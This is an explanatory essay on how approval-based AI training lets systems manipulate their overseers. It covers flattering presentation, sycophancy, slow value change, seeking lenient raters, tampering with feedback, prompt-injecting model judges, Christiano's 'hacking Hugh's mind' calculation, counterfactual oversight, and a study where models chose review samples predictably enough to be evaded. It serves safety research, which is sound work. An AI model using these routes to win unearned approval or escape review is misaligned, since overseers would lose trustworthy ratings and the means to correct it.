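# Manipulation of the Overseer in Approval-Based AI

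## Approval as a target, and the ways an overseer can be manipulated

Designers can give an AI system an outcome to bring about, such as a clean house, or they can give it an approval-based target, which means that the system should do what its overseer approves of. The overseer is the person, group or model whose approval counts. If a cleaning robot's target is a clean house and it measures cleanliness by the amount of visible dust, it can score well by sweeping the dust under the carpet. A robot with an approval-based target looks for actions that its owner would rate highly, and she would not rate that one highly if she knew about it. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known version of the idea in 2014, an agent that always takes the action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.

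Approval is an appealing target because people often recognize good conduct that they could never have spelled out in advance. But an owner may also approve of a cleaning robot's work without knowing that it swept the dirt under the carpet. Because approval depends on the overseer's judgment, an AI that talks to the overseer, or controls what the overseer sees, can gain approval without doing anything better.

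The overseer varies between systems, and often within one. Designers act as overseers when they write guidelines or inspect a new model's behavior, and paid raters do when they compare answers. Users become overseers when a company trains on their thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering. The overseer can also be another model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes learning from AI feedback, in which a language model ranks the answers, as a major new trend. Early studies found results about as good as with human raters, or better, at much lower cost. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, the ranking model applies a written list of principles that people chose. Model overseers don't get tired, but they have other weaknesses. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) recounts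 earlier findings that model judges are biased by an answer's position and favor longer answers and their own outputs.

### How approval enters training

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict the next word of a text. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide what follows into three stages. Raters first compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. To take an example from *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the question might be how language and thought relate, with an answer A and an answer B. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number r, and in the usual setup its predicted probability that a rater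 prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of their comparisons, according to the same kind of formula that chess federations use to turn Elo ratings into odds. In the last stage, the designers adjust the language model so that its answers earn as high an r as possible. The reward model does the scoring, so people see few of these answers.

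"Approval" can mean the rating a person gave, the rating the reward model predicts, or the rating an overseer would give after careful, undisturbed thought. This third kind, considered approval, is hypothetical, so nobody records it. Discussions of the subject often confuse the three.

A reward model can mispredict what people would approve of, because it is trained on a limited set of comparisons and the system in training drifts toward outputs unlike any in that set. The system may start producing stock phrases that the reward model overrates and that any rater would mark down. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It is not manipulation, because no person has been fooled.

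People can also make judgments that they themselves would consider mistaken. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common errors in preference data include mistaking length for helpfulness and preferring fluent wrong answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters under sustained strain may favor responses they would not endorse on reflection. The paper acknowledges that the size of this effect is unknown, but it identifies a blind spot that applies to any shared bias. Developers usually check a reward model against ratings they held back from training. If those ratings come from the same raters, the check cannot reveal an error that all of them make.

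A better reward model predicts raters' approval more accurately, but it does not correct the raters' mistakes. If raters are persuaded by confidently stated errors, an accurate reward model will reward those errors. A language model trained with it can therefore learn to mislead people it has never interacted with.

### Manipulation and honest persuasion

An AI manipulates its overseer when it raises their approval by bypassing or damaging their judgment instead of giving them good reasons. Honest persuasion also raises approval, but an assistant that explains why an odd-looking repair is the right one has earned its higher rating. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the two by their effect on the target's reasoning. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and leaves room for reflection, so it succeeds only if the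 evidence survives scrutiny. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information to prevent proper scrutiny. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features in existing definitions of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and show that each is hard to define precisely.

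A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the system's decisions through the state of the world to its reward. If a path from decision to reward passes through a person's beliefs or moods, the system may gain by changing them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) caution in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that such a path shows only that the incentive could exist, although the absence of any path rules it out. Carroll and colleagues think the incentive is likely in RLHF, because training without constraints favors whatever wins raters' approval. But a system may be too weak to act on an incentive, and it may also manipulate people without one, for instance by imitating manipulative characters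 in the novels it learned from.

Intent is harder to assess. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective, which separates systematic manipulation from accidents. One definition they review, modeled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is difficult to establish when the system's model of the world is implicit in a neural network, and there is no agreed test. Akbulut and colleagues still define manipulation as deliberate, which seems too narrow for approval-based training. If raters reward a confident tone, training will strengthen it whether or not the model has anything resembling a plan to mislead them.

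Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. It is hard to specify what the person must be unaware of. Few users understand how a chatbot's designers trained it, so by a strict standard almost everything the chatbot does would count as covert.

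Manipulation can also be judged by whether it does harm. A natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the act, but this needs a baseline, and people's views change anyway, often for the better. Some influence that exploits inertia may do good, as when a government changes the default on its organ donor form. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process, which is the subversion of someone's reasoning, whatever the result.

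The way approval is won matters most to an overseer. A rater whom a chatbot has charmed into giving a top score has lost nothing and may have enjoyed the conversation, but the score no longer carries much information about whether the answer was good, which was the whole reason for requesting a score.

Many cases remain borderline. A graphic warning about smoking may give smokers no new information, yet it isn't clearly manipulative. A program that orders math exercises to build a student's confidence is designed to influence the student's beliefs and would be useless if it didn't. One reasonable test is whether the overseer would still approve after seeing how the AI won the approval. But this test assumes that the overseer has a considered approval, and Ghafouri and colleagues give reason to doubt that it always exists. People asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often construct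 a preference on the spot from the question's wording and context, and some answer without having an opinion. If the overseer had no settled view, it is unclear what a slanted presentation has distorted. The problem is much smaller when one answer is plainly better than another, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept is true of many rating tasks.

### Five routes to unearned approval

The simplest way to manipulate an overseer is *flattering presentation of an act*. Suppose a builder photographs a new kitchen from the one angle that hides a crooked cupboard. The pictures are genuine, but the customer approves of a slightly better kitchen than the one she has. An AI that reports on its own work can do the same by choosing what to mention. Raters also like long, fluent answers, so polish wins approval even when nobody intended it to.

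A *false or one-sided argument* goes further by giving the overseer bad reasons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but hearing about them leaves you with a false impression. Outright deception is a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) notes that it requires the manipulator to identify what the target cannot independently verify, and then to keep a false story consistent.

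Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, draws on both of these routes. Much of the research covers only agreement with a user's stated opinion, a tendency that *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) connects with raters who may favor agreeable responses. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that excessive praise is also sycophancy, and finds that most of it is about the user's work rather than the user. Ajeya Cotra's older description, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) takes up, fits the overseer's predicament best: sycophants do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" and disregard the long-term consequences.

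The third route is *slow change of the overseer's beliefs or values*. Suppose a video service spends a year moving an occasional viewer toward outrage clips, until he wants them and rates the service highly for supplying them. Each recommendation changes him only slightly. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in one step, so this route is available mainly to systems that optimize over many steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) warns more generally that an agent optimized for total user satisfaction may influence users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Asking people afterwards is a weak safeguard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to judge a course of events by whether the person endorses it according to the preferences they have at the end. This sensibly catches actions that please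 now and cause regret later, but a viewer whose preferences the service has changed may endorse the change.

An AI can also gain approval without influencing anyone's thinking, by *seeking out the overseers who are easiest to please*. It might steer difficult work toward lenient raters, or save its worst conduct for users who won't object. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* describes a related pressure: an AI that follows instructions will by default predict more success in futures where its user gives it easier instructions. Seeking out lenient overseers fits the definition of manipulation least clearly, because each verdict may be the honest opinion of the person who gave it, but the AI has still bypassed the judgment of stricter overseers.

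The last route is *tampering with the feedback channel*. A restaurant owner who throws away the complaints in the comment box each night changes the record of the diners' opinions but not the opinions themselves. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. *REALab* (2020), which presents a platform for studying such problems, compares replacing a rating mechanism in this way with nudging a user's average rating by directing their attention. Replacement is more drastic and lasts longer, which makes it more attractive to the agent, but it may also be easier for designers to block in advance.

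Some authors use "tampering" more broadly. Everitt and colleagues define feedback tampering as influencing how people train the reward function, and later writers have applied the term to manipulating users into giving better feedback. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses "tampering" for a recommender that gains reward by changing its users' interests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls the behavior it studies "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user.

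The narrow sense is useful in practice because it separates problems that need different remedies. Presentation, argument, slow change and the choice of lenient overseers all work through somebody's judgment, and the channel then accurately transmits a sincere verdict. Tampering bypasses judgment, so access controls and tamper-proof logs help against it, but they don't help when a rater sincerely believes a bad answer was good.

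The distinction between misleading an overseer and bypassing it is less clear when the overseer is a model. Persuasion and deception still apply, and *Inter-Agent Influence* defines both for AI agents. But an answer can also contain text that a model judge mistakes for an instruction to award full marks, an attack known as prompt injection. It is hard to say which of these prompt injection does, because the judge receives the answer and its instructions as one stream of text.

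## Christiano's approval-directed agent and the brainwashing objection

Most ways of gaining unearned approval require a real overseer who reads a report, hears an argument or watches a video. The approval-directed agent that Christiano described in December 2014 seems to avoid them, because its overseer rarely has to rate anything. Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur in the essay, which is reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

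The easiest version to picture uses a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each possible action, the program uses this system to predict how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose Arthur handles Hugh's email and an old colleague proposes a meeting. Arthur might predict 0.4 for declining, 0.6 for accepting and 0.8 for checking with Hugh first, so it would check with Hugh.

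Arthur's target is therefore the approval Hugh would give after thinking it over, not a rating he has actually given. A later restatement, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, writes the target as V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider action a to be good "upon reflection". Defining V formally would require formal definitions of the operator and of reflection, and Christiano was hesitant about the ones he had tried. He also worried that someone who reflects for a very long time may stop caring about the real world or decide that they are living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions seemed safer to him.

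Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once, even while he is at the beach. He can also, hypothetically, spend hours with powerful computers and a staff of assistants on a decision that Arthur makes in a millisecond. The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess sacrifice that Hugh would consider a blunder even after long study, it won't play the move. Christiano hoped to loosen this limit gradually by having each Arthur help Hugh become a better overseer for the next one.

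Christiano also expected design mistakes to have mild effects. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would work carelessly, and somebody would notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it.

### Why Arthur would leave Hugh's judgment alone

Suppose Arthur could earn higher ratings later by flattering Hugh for a month. An agent that maximizes its total ratings has a reason to do this. Arthur doesn't, because it chooses each action only by that action's predicted rating, and the flattery would raise the ratings of later actions.

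A plan to brainwash Hugh fails for a related reason. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains it with a 2018 comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of a utility function may edit the function so that it always gives a high number. If the agent instead scores its plans with its current function, the plan to edit usually scores badly. Demski suggested that approval-direction applies the same trick to a person. Hugh as he is today evaluates the plan to brainwash him and disapproves of it.

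The argument is less secure when Arthur has to learn what approval means from examples. Arthur then keeps a statistical model of what it observes and of how Hugh rates actions at each step. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, even one Arthur never took. Christiano accepted that a clever enough Arthur would come to understand "approval" as whatever Hugh later types in, but wrote that Arthur still "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". He contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and maximizes its total future reward. But he added that Arthur's predictions depend on predictions about itself, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. He would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

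A reader of the original post thought the claim was still too strong, because Arthur seemed like a version of AIXI that cares only about its next reward. Such an agent won't spend a month on flattery, but it would send a single message that could exploit a flaw in human psychology and make Hugh enter the maximum score.

Christiano answered that an action can affect a rating both by being what Hugh rates and by changing Hugh. The short-sighted AIXI considers both effects, while Arthur considers only the first. In Christiano's example, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose Hugh would ordinarily rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6. The short-sighted AIXI expects a rating of 0.7 if it does X and 0.6 if it does Y, so it does X. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood. Hugh rates Y above X both in his ordinary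 mood (0.6 to 0.5) and after X has raised his ratings (0.8 to 0.7), so Arthur does Y.

This works because X raises every rating equally. A more targeted manipulation would make Hugh favor the manipulation itself, and when the reader pressed this point Christiano worked through a case with two actions, one that does nothing and one that hacks Hugh's mind. Suppose the unhacked Hugh gives 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to the hack, and the hacked Hugh gives 0.2 to doing nothing and 1.0 to the hack. The short-sighted AIXI compares 0.9 with 1.0 and hacks. Arthur doesn't know which Hugh will enter the ratings, so it averages over both, using its own estimate p of the probability that the hack will happen:

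Doing nothing: 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.9 − 0.7p

Hacking: 0.1 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 0.1 + 0.9p

(Christiano's comment swaps the two weights, but his conclusion requires the order used here.) With these numbers, Arthur hacks Hugh if p is above one half. But p is a prediction of Arthur's own behavior, so Arthur will do whichever it expects to do, hack Hugh or leave him alone. Christiano said that it was hard to know what would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to break the tie.

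The learning version removes the standing incentive to manipulate Hugh but does not guarantee that Arthur won't. Christiano relied more on two other protections. The first is to keep the set of actions small enough that it probably contains no attack that succeeds in a single step. The second is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. The second is more thorough because it sets p to zero in the formula, so only the unhacked Hugh's opinion counts, and he prefers doing nothing by 0.9 to 0.1. But it requires ratings of actions that never took place, which later proposals try to supply through rare random checks.

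Neither protection stops an outsider from entering ratings in Hugh's place, which the essay lists as a pitfall. If Arthur expects these ratings, that expectation may influence its behavior before the ratings exist, and that behavior may give the outsider the chance to enter them.

### A search that brainwashes the simulated Hugh

When Christiano republished the essay in 2018, a commenter raised an objection about the risk to the hypothetical Hugh rather than the real one. With an unlimited computer and a scan of Hugh exact to the atom, a program could start a fresh copy of Hugh in a box for each action Arthur could take, give him a detailed description of the action, and have him show his approval on a dial. Arthur would then take the action with the highest reading. According to the commenter, this procedure will find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving.

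This can happen without Arthur wanting to deceive anyone. The program picks the highest-scoring item from a very long list, and a text that breaks the reader's judgment scores higher than an honest description of a good idea. Demski's argument covers only a plan *about* brainwashing, which a clear-headed Hugh reads and rejects. In the commenter's case, the description itself brainwashes the copy of Hugh before he reaches for the dial.

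*User maximization* (Yudkowsky, 2016) states the general principle that an AI optimizing a quantity that includes an interaction with the user is also optimizing the user. The pressure toward easier instructions, mentioned earlier, arises when the user's instructions are a variable inside the formula the AI maximizes. If they are a constant outside it, the AI has nothing to gain from influencing the user. By this test, Arthur has no incentive to manipulate the real Hugh, because Arthur's action cannot alter a rating from Hugh as he is now. But the simulated Hugh is still a variable inside the formula, because every candidate action comes with a text for him to read.

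One of several replies to the commenter was that the search finds a brainwashing sequence only if it runs over whole sequences and asks Hugh to approve each as a unit. A search over single actions just looks for ones that Hugh approves of. Small actions do help, since a proposal to turn a robot's wheel by two degrees leaves little room for hypnosis. But if the system writes, a single action can be an entire email, which is long enough to contain a misleading argument. Very small actions are also hard to judge. A reader of the original post objected that if Arthur says only that it wants to move its foot over here, Hugh can think for hours and still have no opinion, even if the step is the first towards releasing a virus. Hugh needs to know what the step is for, but an explanation of its purpose might also mislead him.

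Another reply was that the chosen actions would do harm only when described to Hugh, not when Arthur carried them out. This is partly right. The search picked the action for the effect of its description, so there is no particular reason to expect the action itself to be malicious. It could be something pointless, like moving a chair. But it could also be harmful, because the only check on it was Hugh's judgment, which the description disabled. The reply fails when the action is to say something. If Arthur is choosing a message to send to the real Hugh, an accurate description of the action includes the message, so words that overwhelm the copy are likely to overwhelm the real Hugh too.

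The most substantial reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process generates the options, since a weak generator rarely produces an argument that fools a strong judge. But the reply conceded that even with a dumb generator, a long enough search will still turn up actions that Hugh judges badly. Christiano's later program, iterated amplification, aims to give the overseer this advantage by using AI assistants to strengthen it before training each new agent. The "IDA" in the 2026 essay's title refers to this program and stands for iterated distillation and amplification.

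Suppose one description in 10,000 earns a top rating from Hugh regardless of the action's merit, and the generator draws its options independently. A search of n options then has a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of including at least one such description.

| Options searched | Chance of at least one misleading description |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

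If honest proposals seldom earn a perfect score, a misleading description wins nearly every time it turns up. Hugh is therefore reliable when he judges ten options but useless when he judges 100,000, even though he is no easier to fool with any one description. If only one description in a million fools him, the chance that a search of 100,000 options includes such a description falls to about 9.5 percent, but a search of ten million brings it back to near certainty. The risk depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of options, and designers have to keep that product well below one.

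A long search also improves quality less than one might expect. If the true quality of the options follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 is about 4.4 above it. The longer search gains roughly three standard deviations in quality, while the chance of a misleading winner rises from negligible to nearly certain. This favors short searches, though they limit how much of Arthur's ability anyone can use.

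Real searches don't draw options at random, which can raise or lower the risk of manipulation. A generator that imitates sensible human proposals might almost never produce a hypnotic text. One that learns from earlier scores produces more options like those that scored well, so it may find such a text long before it has tried 10,000 options.

No one will have an atom-exact copy of Hugh, either. *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* points out, following Demski, that people cannot inspect the billions or trillions of plans such a system would consider, so a learned model has to stand in for the human. The model has errors of its own. Some descriptions would leave the real Hugh unmoved but still get a perfect score from the model, and these add to the one in 10,000. The essay also raises the problem of competence. If Arthur considers a plan in a branch of physics Hugh has never heard of,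 a faithful imitation of Hugh cannot tell whether the plan is any good.

### Approving the reasoning as well as the act

Christiano's 2014 essay had already proposed a different answer, which was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Christiano noted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Under his proposal, Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly, not because it helps find the top-rated action.

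Suppose Hugh's roof leaks and Arthur has to recommend a repair. Early in its reasoning, Arthur could list repairs that would stop the leak, or it could list phrases that reassure homeowners whatever the state of the roof. Hugh would approve of the first step and disapprove of the second, so Arthur never lists the phrases. Because it doesn't search for a misleading recommendation, it doesn't need to recognize and reject one at the end. In the table's terms, the aim is to prevent the long search.

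The remedy assumes that Hugh is coherent, meaning that steps he rates highly add up to behavior he would approve of. Christiano states this condition openly. It is demanding because committees and individuals often approve every step toward a result they dislike. Hugh must also understand the steps. Christiano suggested giving him the time and resources to follow Arthur's thoughts, or letting Arthur change how it thinks only in ways Hugh can understand.

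Several readers doubted that the remedy removes errors, and one could not see how it would do more than move them down a level. Arthur also chooses each step of reasoning by taking the highest-rated option, and Hugh can misjudge steps as he can misjudge actions. The arithmetic partly supports this doubt. If Arthur takes 1,000 steps, chooses each from ten options and faces the same one-in-10,000 error rate, it considers 10,000 options in all, and the chance of at least one misleading step is again 63 percent. But a misleading step does less damage than a misleading final decision, because it affects only one small choice and later steps may expose the mistake. Descriptions of small steps are also short, so the error rate should be lower. On balance the change looks like an improvement, provided that errors don't build on one another.

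Another reader suspected that the problem would recur at every level. Christiano replied that it causes trouble only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. Arthur can't ask for Hugh's approval before every operation, such as moving a number between two registers, because the requests would never end. Below the lowest approval-directed level, Arthur runs on fixed instructions and simple heuristics. These are harmless if they only carry out their intended functions. If they amount to a search for high ratings, Arthur will again be searching for Hugh's errors, at a level below the steps that Hugh supervises.

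People may already do something like this. In the 2026 essay's example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But while he is still considering the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. If the essay's account of pride is right, a capable mind can have an imagined overseer judge its plans, and that judgment can stop it from deceiving the real one. The essay gives no method for building such a mind, and Alex may still cheat if he wants something else badly enough. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good.

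Christiano thought the most important open question about the design was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without creating goal-directed behavior inside it. In 2014 he thought designers would fail if they used the common approach of searching through many possible agents and judging them only by their outward behavior. They would have little control over how the chosen agent reasons, and an agent that maximizes reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere. Training a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score, raises much the same difficulty. Christiano later withdrew his conclusion and wrote that such methods could probably produce approval-directed agents. He made it his main priority to get the design to work with these methods or to understand exactly what prevents it.

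## Counterfactual oversight: predicting an overseer who rarely looks

To protect more thoroughly against brainwashing, Christiano defined approval as the rating Hugh would give an action if the action were not taken. But a system has trouble learning to predict ratings that nobody ever gives. In an essay reproduced in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano described a way to actually consult Hugh once in a while.

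The essay starts from three familiar kinds of supervision. An autonomous system works without a human, a human in the loop tells the system what to do, and a human on the loop watches and may override it. Christiano added a fourth, the human in the counterfactual loop. The system consults its overseer only with a very small probability, but it always does what it thinks the overseer would have told it to do if consulted.

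### The coin and the prediction

Suppose a shop uses such a system to settle refund requests, with a manager as its overseer. When a request arrives, the system flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example, it comes up heads 0.001 percent of the time, or once in 100,000 flips. The manager receives the details of the case and gives feedback only if the coin comes up heads, possibly long after the system has acted. Either way, the system predicts what she would say if the coin came up heads, and acts as if she had said it.

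If her feedback is a rating R, the rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest

E[R | *a*, check],

which is the rating the system expects for *a*, given that a check occurs. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which reproduces a more detailed proposal of Christiano's, states the training target in almost these terms. If the system predicts that the manager would give 0.8 to a full refund, 0.5 to a voucher and 0.2 to a refusal, it pays the refund, even though she will almost certainly never hear of it. The rarity of checks makes no difference to this choice, because it scales down the expected reward of all three actions by the same factor.

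Although the system acts on a prediction anyway, Christiano keeps the coin flip because real consultations give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. The question of what the overseer would say if asked can be unclear when nobody ever asks her. If the system can't foresee the coin flip, answering that question becomes an ordinary conditional prediction, the kind any useful predictor has to make. Christiano thought that a predictor able to handle more remote hypotheticals might not need a real overseer. For example, designers could ask it what Bob would say if they had trained him for the job.

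The overseer's memory and the system's need for data limit how rare the checks can be. An overseer who steps in too rarely may forget what to do, but this is a weak limit, since one person can oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. A sophisticated system needs few direct observations because it can draw on what it knows about people. Someone who has heard a colleague say "please be careful with those boxes" will expect an objection to any plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may have to consult its overseer regularly, although many similar systems can share the results.

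Like Hugh, the manager can take hours over a decision the system made in a second. The overseer could also be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy. For simple cases, he suggested recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and testing whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts the result. If the AI does, the case for having a human actually approve each act becomes much weaker.

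### A random sample of real use

Christiano later argued that the scheme is less unusual than it looks. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he describes the usual way to build a learning system: people collect and label examples, train the system on them, then put it to use. This can go wrong when the world changes, or when the examples contain a coincidence that the system learns as a rule. If every fraudulent request in the shop's old records came from a new account, the system may learn to refuse new customers and turn away thousands of honest ones at Christmas.

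The standard remedy is to keep collecting examples during use and to make them resemble the cases the system will meet, ideally by drawing them at random from those cases. Counterfactual oversight does this by labeling a small random sample of real decisions and training on the labels as they arrive. The sample is drawn after the system has decided, so any refund may become a training example, and the system can't predict which. Christiano wrote that as long as the learner can't predict the draw, there is a formal guarantee against any noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases it handles unobserved.

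This removes a weakness of ordinary testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how adversarial training can fail when an intelligent system avoids catastrophic behavior because it suspects it is in training. Under counterfactual oversight, the system has no signs of training to look for. But a system willing to accept a 0.001 percent chance of a check could still misbehave once without knowing whether it is in training.

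Christiano expected that researchers would rarely need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this. That may be right, but recent results suggest that the AI shouldn't make the draw itself. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1 percent of made-up customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. In one run of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol picked 17, a plausible number, but all 17 were among the 18 requests with identification numbers in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range. A customer who knew the pattern and controlled the number could have avoided review. The other three models picked too few requests in an earlier run of the same size (none, two and four). When told not to use any field of the request, the models selected nothing.

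When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Ezaki and colleagues suggest generating the numbers in trusted code. No human reviewed any of these requests, so the experiment tested the coin flips but not the oversight. Still, Christiano's guarantee fails if the learner can foresee the coin flip, and a learner that flips the coin by a fixed rule probably can.

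### An oracle that learns only from answers nobody reads

A closely related idea appeared in work on oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle can still influence the world through its answers. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* gives the example of an oracle that predicts a share price of zero. Investors and customers lose confidence, the company goes bankrupt, and the prediction proves exactly right.

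Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Let F be the quantity in question, such as next year's profit, *o* the oracle's answer, and I a marker that equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. With squared error as the penalty, the reward is

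I × −(F − *o*)².

The oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is E[F | erasure], the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change F, so a manipulative one wouldn't improve the oracle's score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, the profit became 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 on its own made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not, because it still predicted the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecasts. A network that learned from public forecasts would have settled on 10.5 for the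 same company, the only forecast that equals the profit it produces (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

The gap between 6 and 7.8 is the method's drawback. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the answer may describe the wrong world. It raises this problem for proposals such as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which would ask an AI to estimate probabilities as if its output had no effect. Whether the objection applies depends on how the answer is used. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that they can then prove false by acting on them, and for that purpose the answer should describe the world in which nobody reads it.

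The objection has little force for oversight. The shop wants to know what the manager would say if she looked at the refund, and in the counterfactual world she does look.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats Christiano's scheme as the same idea applied to predicting a human. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "erasure" is the selection of a case for training. The post adds the important condition that the oracle's output must not influence the correct answer in any way. People may study the question, but they must not see the output until they have produced the label.

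### Someone has to read the proposal

A manager who rates a proposed refund can't meet that condition. The expected outcome E[F | erasure] is the same whatever the oracle writes, but the manager's expected rating has to depend on the action, or it couldn't measure whether the action was any good. The rating then also depends on how the system describes the action, how much she understands and which doubts occur to her.

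Designers could restore the oracle's protection by hiding the system's proposal from the manager. She would read the customer's request and say what she would do, and a simple program would compare her decision with the system's. The system would then learn to imitate her and would have no reader to persuade. But she can often recognize a good solution she would never have thought of, and the comparison would not reward the system for finding it. Christiano mentions imitation as one possible answer to manipulation, but notes that it runs into practical difficulties where AI systems can outperform people or can only do a task in a very inhuman way.

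If the manager does rate proposals, the scheme still prevents some ways of gaining unearned approval. Suppose the system writes her a weekly report on refunds. A flattering report might put her in a generous mood, but on tails nobody rates it, so her mood can't raise its score. The system also gains nothing by flattering her to raise later ratings, because each action is scored only by its own rating, as with Arthur. Both protections assume that training produces a system that optimizes only the current score, which the post on counterfactual oracles lists as an unsolved problem.

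Another opening depends on when she gives her rating. In the original scheme she may respond long after the system has acted. If the action was to send her a gift, the gift has arrived by the time she rates it, and the expected rating given a check includes her gratitude. The more detailed proposal closes this gap. After a review, the system does not carry out the reviewed action but chooses again. The action can then affect its rating only through what the manager reads about it, and designers finally have real ratings of actions that never took place. (A later method, decoupled approval, asks for feedback on an action drawn independently of the one the system carries out.)

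The system can still manipulate the overseer through what she reads during a check, because the rule rewards whatever raises her rating, including a slanted description. At a check rate of 0.001 percent, a weak system gets few chances to learn by trial and error which descriptions work on her, but a strong system may not need those chances. In *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, a commenter similarly argues that a superintelligent oracle could deduce that self-fulfilling prophecies exist even if it never encountered one in training.

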